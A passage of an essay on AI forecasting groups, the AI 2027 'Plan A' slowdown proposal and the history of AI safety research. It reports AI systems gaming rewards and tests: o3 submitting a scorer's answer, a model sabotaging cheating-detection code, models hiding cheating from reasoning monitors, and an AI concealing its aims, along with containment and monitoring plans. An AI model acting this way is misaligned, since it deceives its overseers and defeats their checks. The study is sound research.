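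3. Let companies resume training under a limit on how capable a model may be, which both countries raise at the same rate. Everyone in the world can use the resulting AIs.
4. Stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.
5. Go further only when they are confident of the answer, which in the story is around 2040.

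The agreement does not require trust, because few companies can design advanced AI chips, few factories can make them, and large data centres use too much electricity to hide. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, so a country with ten million could hide about 150,000. They calculate that a secret project with those chips would need more than a decade to produce superintelligence, which is one reason they don't want the slowdown to last much longer than that.

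Companies would also have to publish their research. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, another account of the podcast interview, lists model designs, training methods and safety techniques. Conversations with customers would stay private. Publication would let outsiders look for hidden biases or dangerous practices, and it would weaken the incentive to race because companies could not keep discoveries to themselves. The plan would still keep the finished models secret. In the story's default course, only two months separate AI that beats top experts from superintelligence, so anyone who could copy such a model might reach superintelligence very quickly.

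Safety in the mid-2030s depends on containment, because the authors do not assume that expert-level AIs will share human goals. They would keep these AIs in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and have AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Alexander says these methods would not contain a superintelligence, so the countries must not build one until they have better methods.

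Life in the story changes enormously despite the slowdown. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs. A "citizen's dividend", tied to the amount of computing power, starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later, adjusted for rapidly falling prices. The countries limit economic growth to one doubling a year, which is still far faster than any large economy has ever grown.

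### Could the plan work?

The scenario deliberately has the United States make good decisions, but the authors tried to make everyone else behave realistically. They think China would agree because it is behind and a draw would suit it. They also assume that a serious effort would produce the inspection technology within a year or two. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the technology would initially cost several billion dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

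A reader who commented on the announcement argued that the authors had taken the hardest political step for granted, namely that by 2028 American leaders would believe in superintelligence and see it as inseparable from their rivalry with China. The reader thought that leaders who believed this would be more likely to nationalise the AI companies than to supervise them. The authors expect the leading companies to oppose the plan. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a sympathetic account, notes that they set this problem aside because they assume that America acts wisely.

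In his critique *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson argues that companies would keep building data centres throughout the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, everyone would start racing again with far more computing power. Kokotajlo accepts that it could be ten or even a hundred times as much. With ten times as much, research would probably speed up at most tenfold, at which rate a year's progress would take about five weeks.

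The proposal would put China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement broke down, the United States would move to seize the Chinese chips in Canada, and China would destroy them first. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. This requires a government to destroy some of its most valuable property when it most wants an advantage. Larsen concedes that the building programme makes sense only if the inspections and the promised destruction are both reliable, and if secret projects are dangerous enough to justify growing quickly.

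Others, including MIRI, would prefer a complete halt, which the authors call Plan S. They object that treaties end. Russia suspended the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons in 2023, and it expired in 2026. A world that had merely stopped for ten years might resume the race no better prepared. But publishing all research is also risky, because secret projects can use any efficient methods it reveals, and publication can't be undone. The authors say readers should favour Plan S if they expect the agreement to last and doubt that more capable AI will help much with safety.

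The podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, asked Kokotajlo why companies couldn't just fix problems as they appeared, as OpenAI was trying to do after its models broke into Hugging Face. He answered that a capable AI might hide its real aims until it no longer needed to, so the most serious failures might not appear in time to be fixed. He thought that even a decade might be too short for human researchers alone, but that a billion trustworthy AIs working 100 times as fast might manage in a few years. The plan starts with containment because it needs some of the AIs to be trustworthy before anyone knows how to make superintelligence trustworthy.

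Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before inviting China to do the same, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress and would slow down too. Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* lists an interview in which he responds to Davidson and explains why he changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

### Who read the scenarios

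Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the American vice-president, JD Vance. In May 2025, Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. *Plan A* is largely an attempt to answer that objection, but Vance has not publicly said whether he has read it.

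Most of the evidence about other officials comes from the group or from descriptions of its work. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, says policymakers were among the more than 200 people who took part in the tabletop exercise, but does not name them. The AI Futures Project wrote on a fundraising page that it would continue to accept invitations to meet influential policymakers, such as members of Congress. Some have evidently asked for meetings, but the page does not describe what they did afterwards.

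The clearest sign of interest from industry is still that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo after his 2021 scenario. No leading AI company appears to have formally replied to *AI 2027* or *Plan A*. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that *Plan A* would persuade officials, because they would find much of it too strange. Its authors had worried about this too, and moved the discussion of how to auction galaxies to an epilogue.

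## How the planning compared with academic AI safety research

The AI Futures Project could publish *AI 2027* as soon as its authors were satisfied with it. University researchers usually have to get through peer review first, and for a long time most avoided the subject of superintelligence altogether.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008, the third year of the Singularity Summits, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He asked a group of colleagues to study where their work might lead, and chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. The others included Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning, Andrew Ng of Stanford and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Nobody from the Singularity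 Institute took part.

After several months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of modifying DNA, but the chairs did not want to push the comparison far. The biologists were dealing with a new, rapidly developing technique and had already paused some experiments, while AI researchers openly described progress in their field as somewhat disappointing.

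*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on long-term concerns wanted scientists to explain to the public how unlikely these outcomes were. It also wanted more research on how to check what a complex system might do. Some panellists asked for clearer definitions of different kinds of intelligence explosion, so that researchers could estimate how likely each was. The panel recommended some of the same work as the Singularity Institute, though it doubted the institute's main reason for doing it.

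The other two subgroups looked at nearer-term problems. One imagined malware that would study people over a long period and then secretly act against them, and urged researchers to work on defences before criminals built it. The other asked who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and how people would respond to machines that appeared to have feelings. All three subjects became practical concerns in the 2020s.

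The panel's scepticism is harder to assess because the interim report gave no probabilities or dates. Selman wrote in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. About five years later many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. It was reasonable to wait for evidence, but if Good was right about the intelligence explosion, researchers who wait for impressive machines will start late.

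*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced the project of the same name, hosted by Stanford, back to the AAAI panel. The project asks a new group of experts to review the field every few years. In 2016, the first group found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humanity.

### Institutes at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley

A few academics had also started to work on the subject. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and wrote *Superintelligence* there. The university's name gave him credibility that the Singularity Institute lacked, but he had to answer to the philosophy faculty, which had other priorities. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money, and the institute closed in April 2024.

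The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge began with a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011. Jaan Tallinn told the philosopher Huw Price that in his more pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. The two founded the centre the next year with the astronomer Martin Rees. It studies AI alongside pandemics, climate change and other threats to humanity.

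Stuart Russell started the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. It was the most technical of the three, and some of its work dealt with problems that the planners had identified but could not solve. One was how to build an off-switch that an AGI could not disable, which the Millennium Project's participants wanted. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues had published part of an answer in 2016, suggesting that a robot be made uncertain about what its owner wants.

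Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing them 10. If it acts at once, the average result is 2 points, and if it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it waits, and the owner allows the action only when it is good, the average is 0.6 × 10, or 6 points, so the robot does best for its owner by waiting and leaving the off switch alone.

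The result depends on the robot's doubt and the owner's judgement. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting. If the owner makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 2 points, the same as acting at once. Engineers would also still have to work out how to give a real system this kind of doubt.

Until quite recently, most academics dismissed the community around these institutes as "very fringe", as the Montreal AI professor David Krueger put it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

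### Puerto Rico

The two sides met in January 2015 at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The organiser was the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before. Musk, Bostrom, Russell and Hassabis attended, and the organisers kept journalists out so people could talk freely.

The institute then published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter did not mention a Singularity or human extinction. Someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away could sign it, because it called only for AI systems to do what people want. Horvitz, Selman and thousands of others signed it.

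A longer document accompanied the letter, and it was probably more important. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute divided the worry about AI into questions that computer scientists already knew how to approach. They separated the technical part into four:

- **Verification:** did the engineers build the system correctly, so that it meets its formal requirements?
- **Validity:** were those the right requirements, or can a system meet all of them and still do harm?
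- **Security:** can an attacker manipulate it?
- **Control:** if the engineers got something wrong, can people still correct it once it is running?

Researchers who would never have applied for funding to reduce existential risk could apply to work on one of these topics. The list also included law, ethics and the effect of AI on jobs.

Musk gave $10 million to pay for the research. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 the institute announced grants to 37 of them, worth about $7 million in all. Open Philanthropy contributed some of the money. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint centre at Oxford and Cambridge, and the others averaged about $150,000. Manuela Veloso, a member of the AAAI panel, received funding to work on systems that explain their decisions, a line of research the panel had recommended in 2009. Russell received a grant to study how machines might learn human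 values. MIRI, now competing for funds on the same terms as university departments, also won a grant.

These sums are small by the AI industry's standards, but they let established academics try working on the subject without having to adopt anyone's view of the Singularity.

### From a worry to an experiment

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It set out five problems and illustrated them with an ordinary cleaning robot. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the paper with turning Bostrom and Yudkowsky's philosophical concerns into a technical research programme.

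| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because going round it takes longer |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it cannot see any mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away something valuable because its owner has no time to check every decision |
| Unsafe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory with methods it learned in an office |

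Reward hacking is the research problem closest to the fear that an AI will pursue the wrong goal. To test that fear, researchers first have to separate what the designers want from what they measure. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot wants a clean room, but the robot gets its reward for seeing no mess. The two usually go together, since cleaning up leaves less mess to see. The prediction is that a system that gets better at earning the reward will eventually find ways to earn it without giving the owner what she wants.

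Researchers then need a setting where they can observe both. OpenAI found one by accident in 2016, in a boat-racing video game. The company rewarded a program for its score, and the program learned to circle a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while its boat crashed and caught fire. The program scored about 20% more than human players but never finished the race.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how choosing a language model's answers by an imperfect score affects their quality. Asking people to judge huge numbers of answers would have cost too much, so they used a large AI model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, then used the smaller models to choose the best of many answers. As the selection became stricter, the smaller models' ratings of the chosen answers kept rising, but the large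 model's ratings rose at first and then fell.

In this method the true score followed a simple formula, d(α − βd). Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from what the language model would ordinarily write, α is how much the selection helps at first, and β is how quickly the flaws in the imitation start to matter. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, which are illustrative values, the results are:

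| Distance from ordinary answers (d) | True score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

A developer with these values should stop at 5. By 10, the benefit is gone, even though the score the developer can see is still rising. Larger imitations had smaller flaws, and the flaws shrank predictably with size. But the experiment treats one AI model's ratings as the truth, so it shows how a measure fails without showing what people want.

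By 2025 reward hacking was a routine fault in commercial models. In June METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at the RE-Bench research tasks. In one attempt it found the answer the scoring program had calculated and submitted it. OpenAI had reported in March that a second model could catch 95% of such cheating in its tests if it read the first model's written reasoning, but only 60% if it saw just the actions. When the company trained models not to write down thoughts about cheating, however, they could learn to cheat without mentioning it.

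Anthropic found in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, a form of reward hacking, also began to misbehave in other ways. When researchers asked it to help write code to detect cheating, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable mostly prevented the wider misbehaviour, but not the cheating itself. As of 2026, researchers can measure reward hacking, catch much of it and limit some of its effects, but they cannot reliably prevent it.

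### The cases side by side

| Group | Main audience | Main product | Who paid | Check on claims | Response to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute and Acceleration Studies Foundation | Technologists and investors | Conferences, guidelines, a roadmap | Sponsors, donors, ticket buyers | Debate with invited critics | Left readers to score the roadmap |
| Singularity Institute | Donors, programmers, mathematicians | Summits, essays, theory | Donors | Online argument, later mathematical proof | Changed its aims, and admitted in 2020 that a research programme had largely failed |
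| Singularity University | Executives | Short courses | Participants, employers, sponsors | Customers' ratings | Replaced much of the teaching each year |
| Millennium Project | The UN and governments | Surveys, scenarios, proposals | Foundations | Ratings and comments from participants | Let participants revise their answers |
| RAND's AGI games | Officials | Games and reports | RAND's own funds and donors | Repeated sessions, review by colleagues | Proposed changes to later games |
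| AI Futures Project | Officials and the public | Scenarios and forecasts | One large donor and a fund | Comparison with events, outside critics | Corrected its model, then replaced it |
| University researchers | Other researchers | Proofs, experiments, papers | Governments, foundations, companies | Peer review and sometimes replication | Publish corrections or new results, often years later |

The AI Futures Project comes closest to academic practice, because it published its calculations and let a hostile reader criticise them in detail. Singularity University is the furthest from it, because customers can enjoy a course and find it useful even if its claims are false.

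The planners' clearest advantage was their early start. Yudkowsky had been writing about the goals of superhuman AI for about eight years when the AAAI panel met. A small group that needs nobody's approval can work on a subject that most specialists find embarrassing, but it can also pursue a bad idea, such as trying to reach the Singularity by 2010.

Organisations outside universities also published faster. Those that expected superhuman AI within two years had little reason to wait for peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

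Academic researchers have been better at building on earlier results. Those who study reward hacking today can start with a definition, several test environments and measurements, while people who want to improve on a Singularity Summit have recordings of the talks to work from.

Experiments can also produce results that nobody reached by argument. In 2022 Adam Gleave's safety nonprofit FAR.AI and several university researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human champion. The program learned to win more than 97% of its games against KataGo by exploiting a blind spot about circular groups of stones, although ordinary amateurs could beat the program itself. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, used the same trick to beat a top program in 14 games out of 15. A weak player can usually be fairly sure of losing to a superhuman one,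 as Yudkowsky's Deep Blue example suggests, and only testing revealed this exception in Go.

Whether the planners could have done such experiments sooner is disputed. In *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, a collection of criticisms from inside the field, Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work by saying that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. The reply was that some work did not need one. For instance, FAR.AI's attack would have been possible soon after the release of Leela Zero, a free Go program, in 2017. Both points are fair, but Hubinger's gets weaker for each year after 2017.

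### A study of the field's culture

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four former Princeton colleagues studied AI safety as a culture. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They looked at how this happens in web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

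Ahmed said in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that they started by looking at grants made by the FTX Future Fund, the charity of cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, which collapsed along with his exchange in 2022. They also looked at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and lists jobs in AI safety.

Their main criticism is that the community's recruiting and its research reinforce each other. A student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, gets career advice from the same circle, and takes a job or grant funded by the circle's donors. She then posts research on a forum, where readers who came by the same route judge it and build on it without formal peer review. She never has to convince anyone who doubts the whole enterprise. Ahmed said the community had also set up its own think tanks and polling organisations, whose results it could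 give to journalists and officials. She thought "safety" was so loosely defined that measurable progress was hard to identify.

This describes a real weakness, and it also applies to several of the planners. Tallinn spoke at a Singularity Summit, co-founded institutes in Cambridge and America, helped pay for RAND's games and sat on Glenn's panel. But how people came to hold a belief does not show whether it is false. Researchers who start with one donor's grants are also more likely to find a connected group, because those grants went to people who knew one another. Ahmed herself described most of the people she had interviewed as earnest, and agreed with a friend who did not want to discard everything they were working on.

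Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, accepted that there was such a community but thought its variety made it hard to dismiss as insular. Its members come from many countries and include computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers. Some build AI for a living and would lose money under strict regulation. This variety only partly answers the charge of insularity, because people from different professions can still have read the same books and depend on the same donors. Frazier himself noted that many members had joined through effective altruism.

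Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division between AI safety and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. They studied 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. But they sorted researchers by keywords, and 51% of those with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. They also left out forums and unreviewed papers, where much of the community that Ahmed described works. The study therefore shows that even conference authors are divided, but provides little evidence about the planners.

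Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examines how well the field checks its own claims. In a pilot review of ten papers, he found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties. The sample is so small that the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%, and nobody else has yet confirmed his judgements. A new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do, but its authors could have asked outsiders to test the claim before publication. Navaie proposes eight rules for the field, including one requiring independent verification.

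Navaie's result suggests that the table above makes academic research look better than it is. Peer reviewers usually read a paper without repeating the experiment. A peer-reviewed paper that nobody has replicated is still better evidence than a forum post that has been neither reviewed nor replicated, but by less than readers might assume from the word "academic".

Researchers have responded to some of the criticism. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how the field has broadened to include technical work on AI governance and "system safety", which covers both the machine and the organisation around it.

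### The move into companies

According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), the field was still so small that it had no independent conference. It has since grown quickly, with much of the growth outside universities. Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Many graduates then go to AI companies or nonprofits, where they can earn more and work faster.

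Researchers also move to companies because the leading models are there. Training a leading model in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, according to Transformer. Krueger said many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the best systems, though some company employees say they have little more access than academics do.

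Paul Christiano's career shows how little now separates planning from academic and industrial research. He attended MIRI's mathematics workshop in 2012, contributed to *Concrete Problems* while at Berkeley and then worked at OpenAI. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where METR began as a project, and by late 2025 was head of safety at the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

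Companies can run experiments that no university could afford, such as Anthropic's study of cheating in the training it uses for its own products. But outsiders can't fully repeat such a study without the company's systems, and the company decides whether to release the results. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, legal and communications staff who checked papers for anything unflattering. He said most of their comments were about appearances, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. His account is anonymous and concerns one company, but unwelcome results are still the ones most likely to be missing from company research.

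The nonprofits avoid this pressure but face another because the field depends on a few donors. Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI between January 2024 and late 2025. It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of this dependence more credible.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned in 2025 that research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, might repeat the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. Scientists who hoped that chimpanzees could learn to sign tended to read sentences into ambiguous gestures. One of them, Herbert Terrace, changed his mind after watching his own videotapes and seeing that his chimpanzee was often copying its teachers. Summerfield and colleagues wanted stricter experiments because they took the risk of scheming seriously. Publishing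 full transcripts of what a model did would allow the same kind of check as Terrace's tapes.

### Advising governments from the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, advises governments in a different way from any of the six cases. Yoshua Bengio, who also sat on Glenn's panel, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed, and its advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Governments requested the first edition after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain.

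The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well the safeguards work. It describes how strong the evidence is and where experts disagree, and makes no policy recommendations. It considers a range of possibilities up to 2030, from a slowdown to much faster progress, whereas the AI Futures Project works out one future in detail. The report says that models have more often exploited loopholes in tests, a form of reward hacking, and recognised when they were being tested, which makes it harder to know how they will behave in use.

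A review of published research can include only what companies and others have chosen to publish, and a yearly report goes out of date quickly. The February edition could not cover the break-in at Hugging Face five months later. It acknowledges that governments may choose the wrong measures if they act before the evidence is in, but may act too late if they wait, a dilemma the planners would recognise.

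Games and reviews are also useful for different questions. A minister can learn from the report that developers cannot yet reliably prevent some kinds of failure, but not who in her own government has the authority to disconnect a data centre. RAND's players discovered within two hours that they needed to know this.

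## What the forums did to public and official expectations

Evidence of a forum's influence may include a journalist describing a conference in an article or an official quoting an essay. Researchers may also find that people change their minds after hearing the ideas, ideally in an experiment where a control group hears something else. A difference in views between attendees and similar people who stayed away is weaker evidence, because the attendees may have held those views before they came.

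None of the organisations in the earlier sections appears to have published a comparison of its audience's beliefs about AI before and after an event. The best evidence comes from documentary records and from researchers who studied forecasts and public opinion for other reasons.

### From the Singularity Summit to the cover of *Time*

In February 2011 *Time* put the Singularity on its cover with the line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The writer, Lev Grossman, described the 2010 Singularity Summit and compared its atmosphere to a mixture of Davos and a UFO convention. He also wrote about the Singularity Institute and Singularity University. *Time* had a circulation of more than three million, while a Summit drew about 1,000 people.

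Grossman wrote mostly about Kurzweil, his exponential curves and his hope of living long enough to live forever. He only briefly mentioned the institute's worry that a superintelligence might not be friendly. General readers therefore learned Kurzweil's version of the Singularity, with a date in the 2040s and a promise of long life, rather than the version held by the people who ran the Summit.

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, also credit Kurzweil with spreading the idea, along with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose work Kurzweil popularised. They treat Vinge and Drexler as minor contributors. Geraci, a professor of religious studies, argues that the story borrows its structure from Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In it, people suffer in weak, mortal bodies until a glorious new world arrives,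 which they enter by uploading their minds into machines. The resemblance may help explain why readers found the forecast easy to remember, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. If Geraci and Robinson are right, bestselling books did more than any meeting to spread the idea, and the Summits mainly gave Kurzweil, who was already famous, another place to present it.

In 2017 Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the AAAI panel, published an analysis of thirty years of *New York Times* articles. They found that discussion of AI rose sharply from 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although fear of losing control of AI grew in the later years. The cause of these changes is unclear, because the Summits were running by 2009 and Singularity University opened that year, while speech recognition and other kinds of machine learning were also improving.

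In November 2026 *Fortune* ran a set of articles titled "Welcome to the Singularity". One of them, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), still quoted Kurzweil, along with five other people. But the lead article opened with a letter in which the founders of a payments company told their investors that the Singularity had already begun.

### Forecasts from AGI conferences and from other researchers

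Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute published an analysis of past AI predictions in 2012. They used a Singularity Institute collection containing 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction, close to the pattern Bostrom later described. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that forecasters tended to choose a date near the end of their own lives.

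Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, but AI Impacts, the forecasting project, later found that the data did not record who was an expert. The pair had misread a column about how each person had reached the prediction, and they accepted the correction. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did. The gap was about five years among the most optimistic in each group and about sixty years among the least optimistic. Futurists were about as optimistic as the AGI researchers.

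In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups with the same questions, which allows a more direct comparison. They asked when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely superintelligence was to follow within 30 years, and how good or bad the result would be for humanity.

| Group | Replies | Median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Average chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
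|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

People at the AGI conferences and the most cited authors differed by only ten years on when human-level AI would arrive, but they disagreed much more about what would follow. The conference group thought superintelligence would almost certainly arrive within three decades of human-level AI, while the most cited authors thought the chance was even. The conference group also put the chance of an existential catastrophe three times as high. They stood out more for believing in something like Good's intelligence explosion than for expecting AGI early.

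They may well have held that belief before they came. Refusals may distort the other groups' results too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus declined because he considered the questionnaire biased. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of those invited replied, and that people who reply to such a survey probably already think AGI is worth discussing.

Later surveys sampled researchers who had published at the main machine-learning conferences, a group less likely to have come through futurist circles. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the autumn 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

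These dates are less reliable than they look. For a question in the 2023 survey about the full automation of all occupations, which sounds like much the same thing, the date was 2116. In a survey AAAI published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, but someone could agree with that and still expect AGI soon by another method.

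### What happens when people hear the arguments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi came closest to properly testing the effect of exposure. In three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, they showed some participants news headlines warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. These participants became more worried about catastrophic risks than the control group was. They were still more worried about present harms, such as bias and false information, than about catastrophic ones, and the headlines did not reduce their concern about present harms. A short message can change what people say in a survey soon afterwards, but the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts.

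People who already have a considered view are harder to persuade. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of whom had excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They read and discussed each other's arguments over about two months. Afterwards, the median concerned participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Their views hardly converged, even though they had far more time than anyone gets at a two-day Summit. However, the groups were small, and the organisers had chosen people who disagreed.

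Public concern about AI rose sharply in 2023, and no single forum can explain the change. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was 52% by August 2023 and 50% in 2025. Between December 2022 and August 2023, millions of people tried a chatbot, but they also saw leading scientists on the news warning about extinction, so the poll results don't show how much each influence contributed.

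A more recent poll, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), found that 79% of Americans thought AI safety was more important than having the most advanced models. It also found that 73% would resist construction of an AI data centre in their neighbourhood. Protesters have mainly complained about electricity bills and noise, and people can strongly oppose the AI industry on those grounds without having heard of the Singularity.

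### The White House in 2016

The forums' vocabulary had reached the White House by October 2016, when a committee of President Obama's science and technology council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee explained how a machine that designs better machines might lead to an "intelligence explosion" or "singularity", but concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy.

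They argued that the government should do nearly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the safety, security and privacy problems of existing systems and pay for long-term research. They agreed with experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away. They also wanted officials to monitor progress and tell senior leaders when AI reached important milestones, which left them a way to change course.

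This is good evidence that officials had heard of the Singularity but weak evidence that it persuaded them. The argument depends on having plenty of time. If AGI is decades away, governments can learn from ordinary failures first. But if it might arrive within a few years, only a government that takes the danger seriously would have a reason to limit the largest training runs.

### The statements of 2023 and 2025

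A nonprofit's work reached a world leader most directly in the spring of 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

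Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed new steps towards global governance of AI. According to Fisher and Severini, he told journalists that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war". He did not name the Center in the passage they quote, but the timing and the comparison with nuclear war make the source fairly clear. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, assured the public that his government was looking carefully at the warning, and hosted the first AI Safety Summit that November.

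Guterres presented the statement as the view of the experts. Fisher and Severini object that experts disagreed about whether AGI was coming and whether it would be dangerous. The Center had collected signatures from people who agreed with the statement and had not surveyed anyone. Signatures can show that a view is respectable, but not that most specialists hold it.

People took the sentence seriously mainly because of who signed it. Hassabis, Shane Legg and David Chalmers had all spoken at Singularity Summits, but Hassabis and Legg already planned to build AGI when they spoke there. Hinton, who had no such history, said that May that he had expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or more to surpass people, but the abilities of recent language models had changed his mind.

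In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the statement, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Obama. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which committed them to little, but they did not sign this call for a ban that would end their companies' main project.

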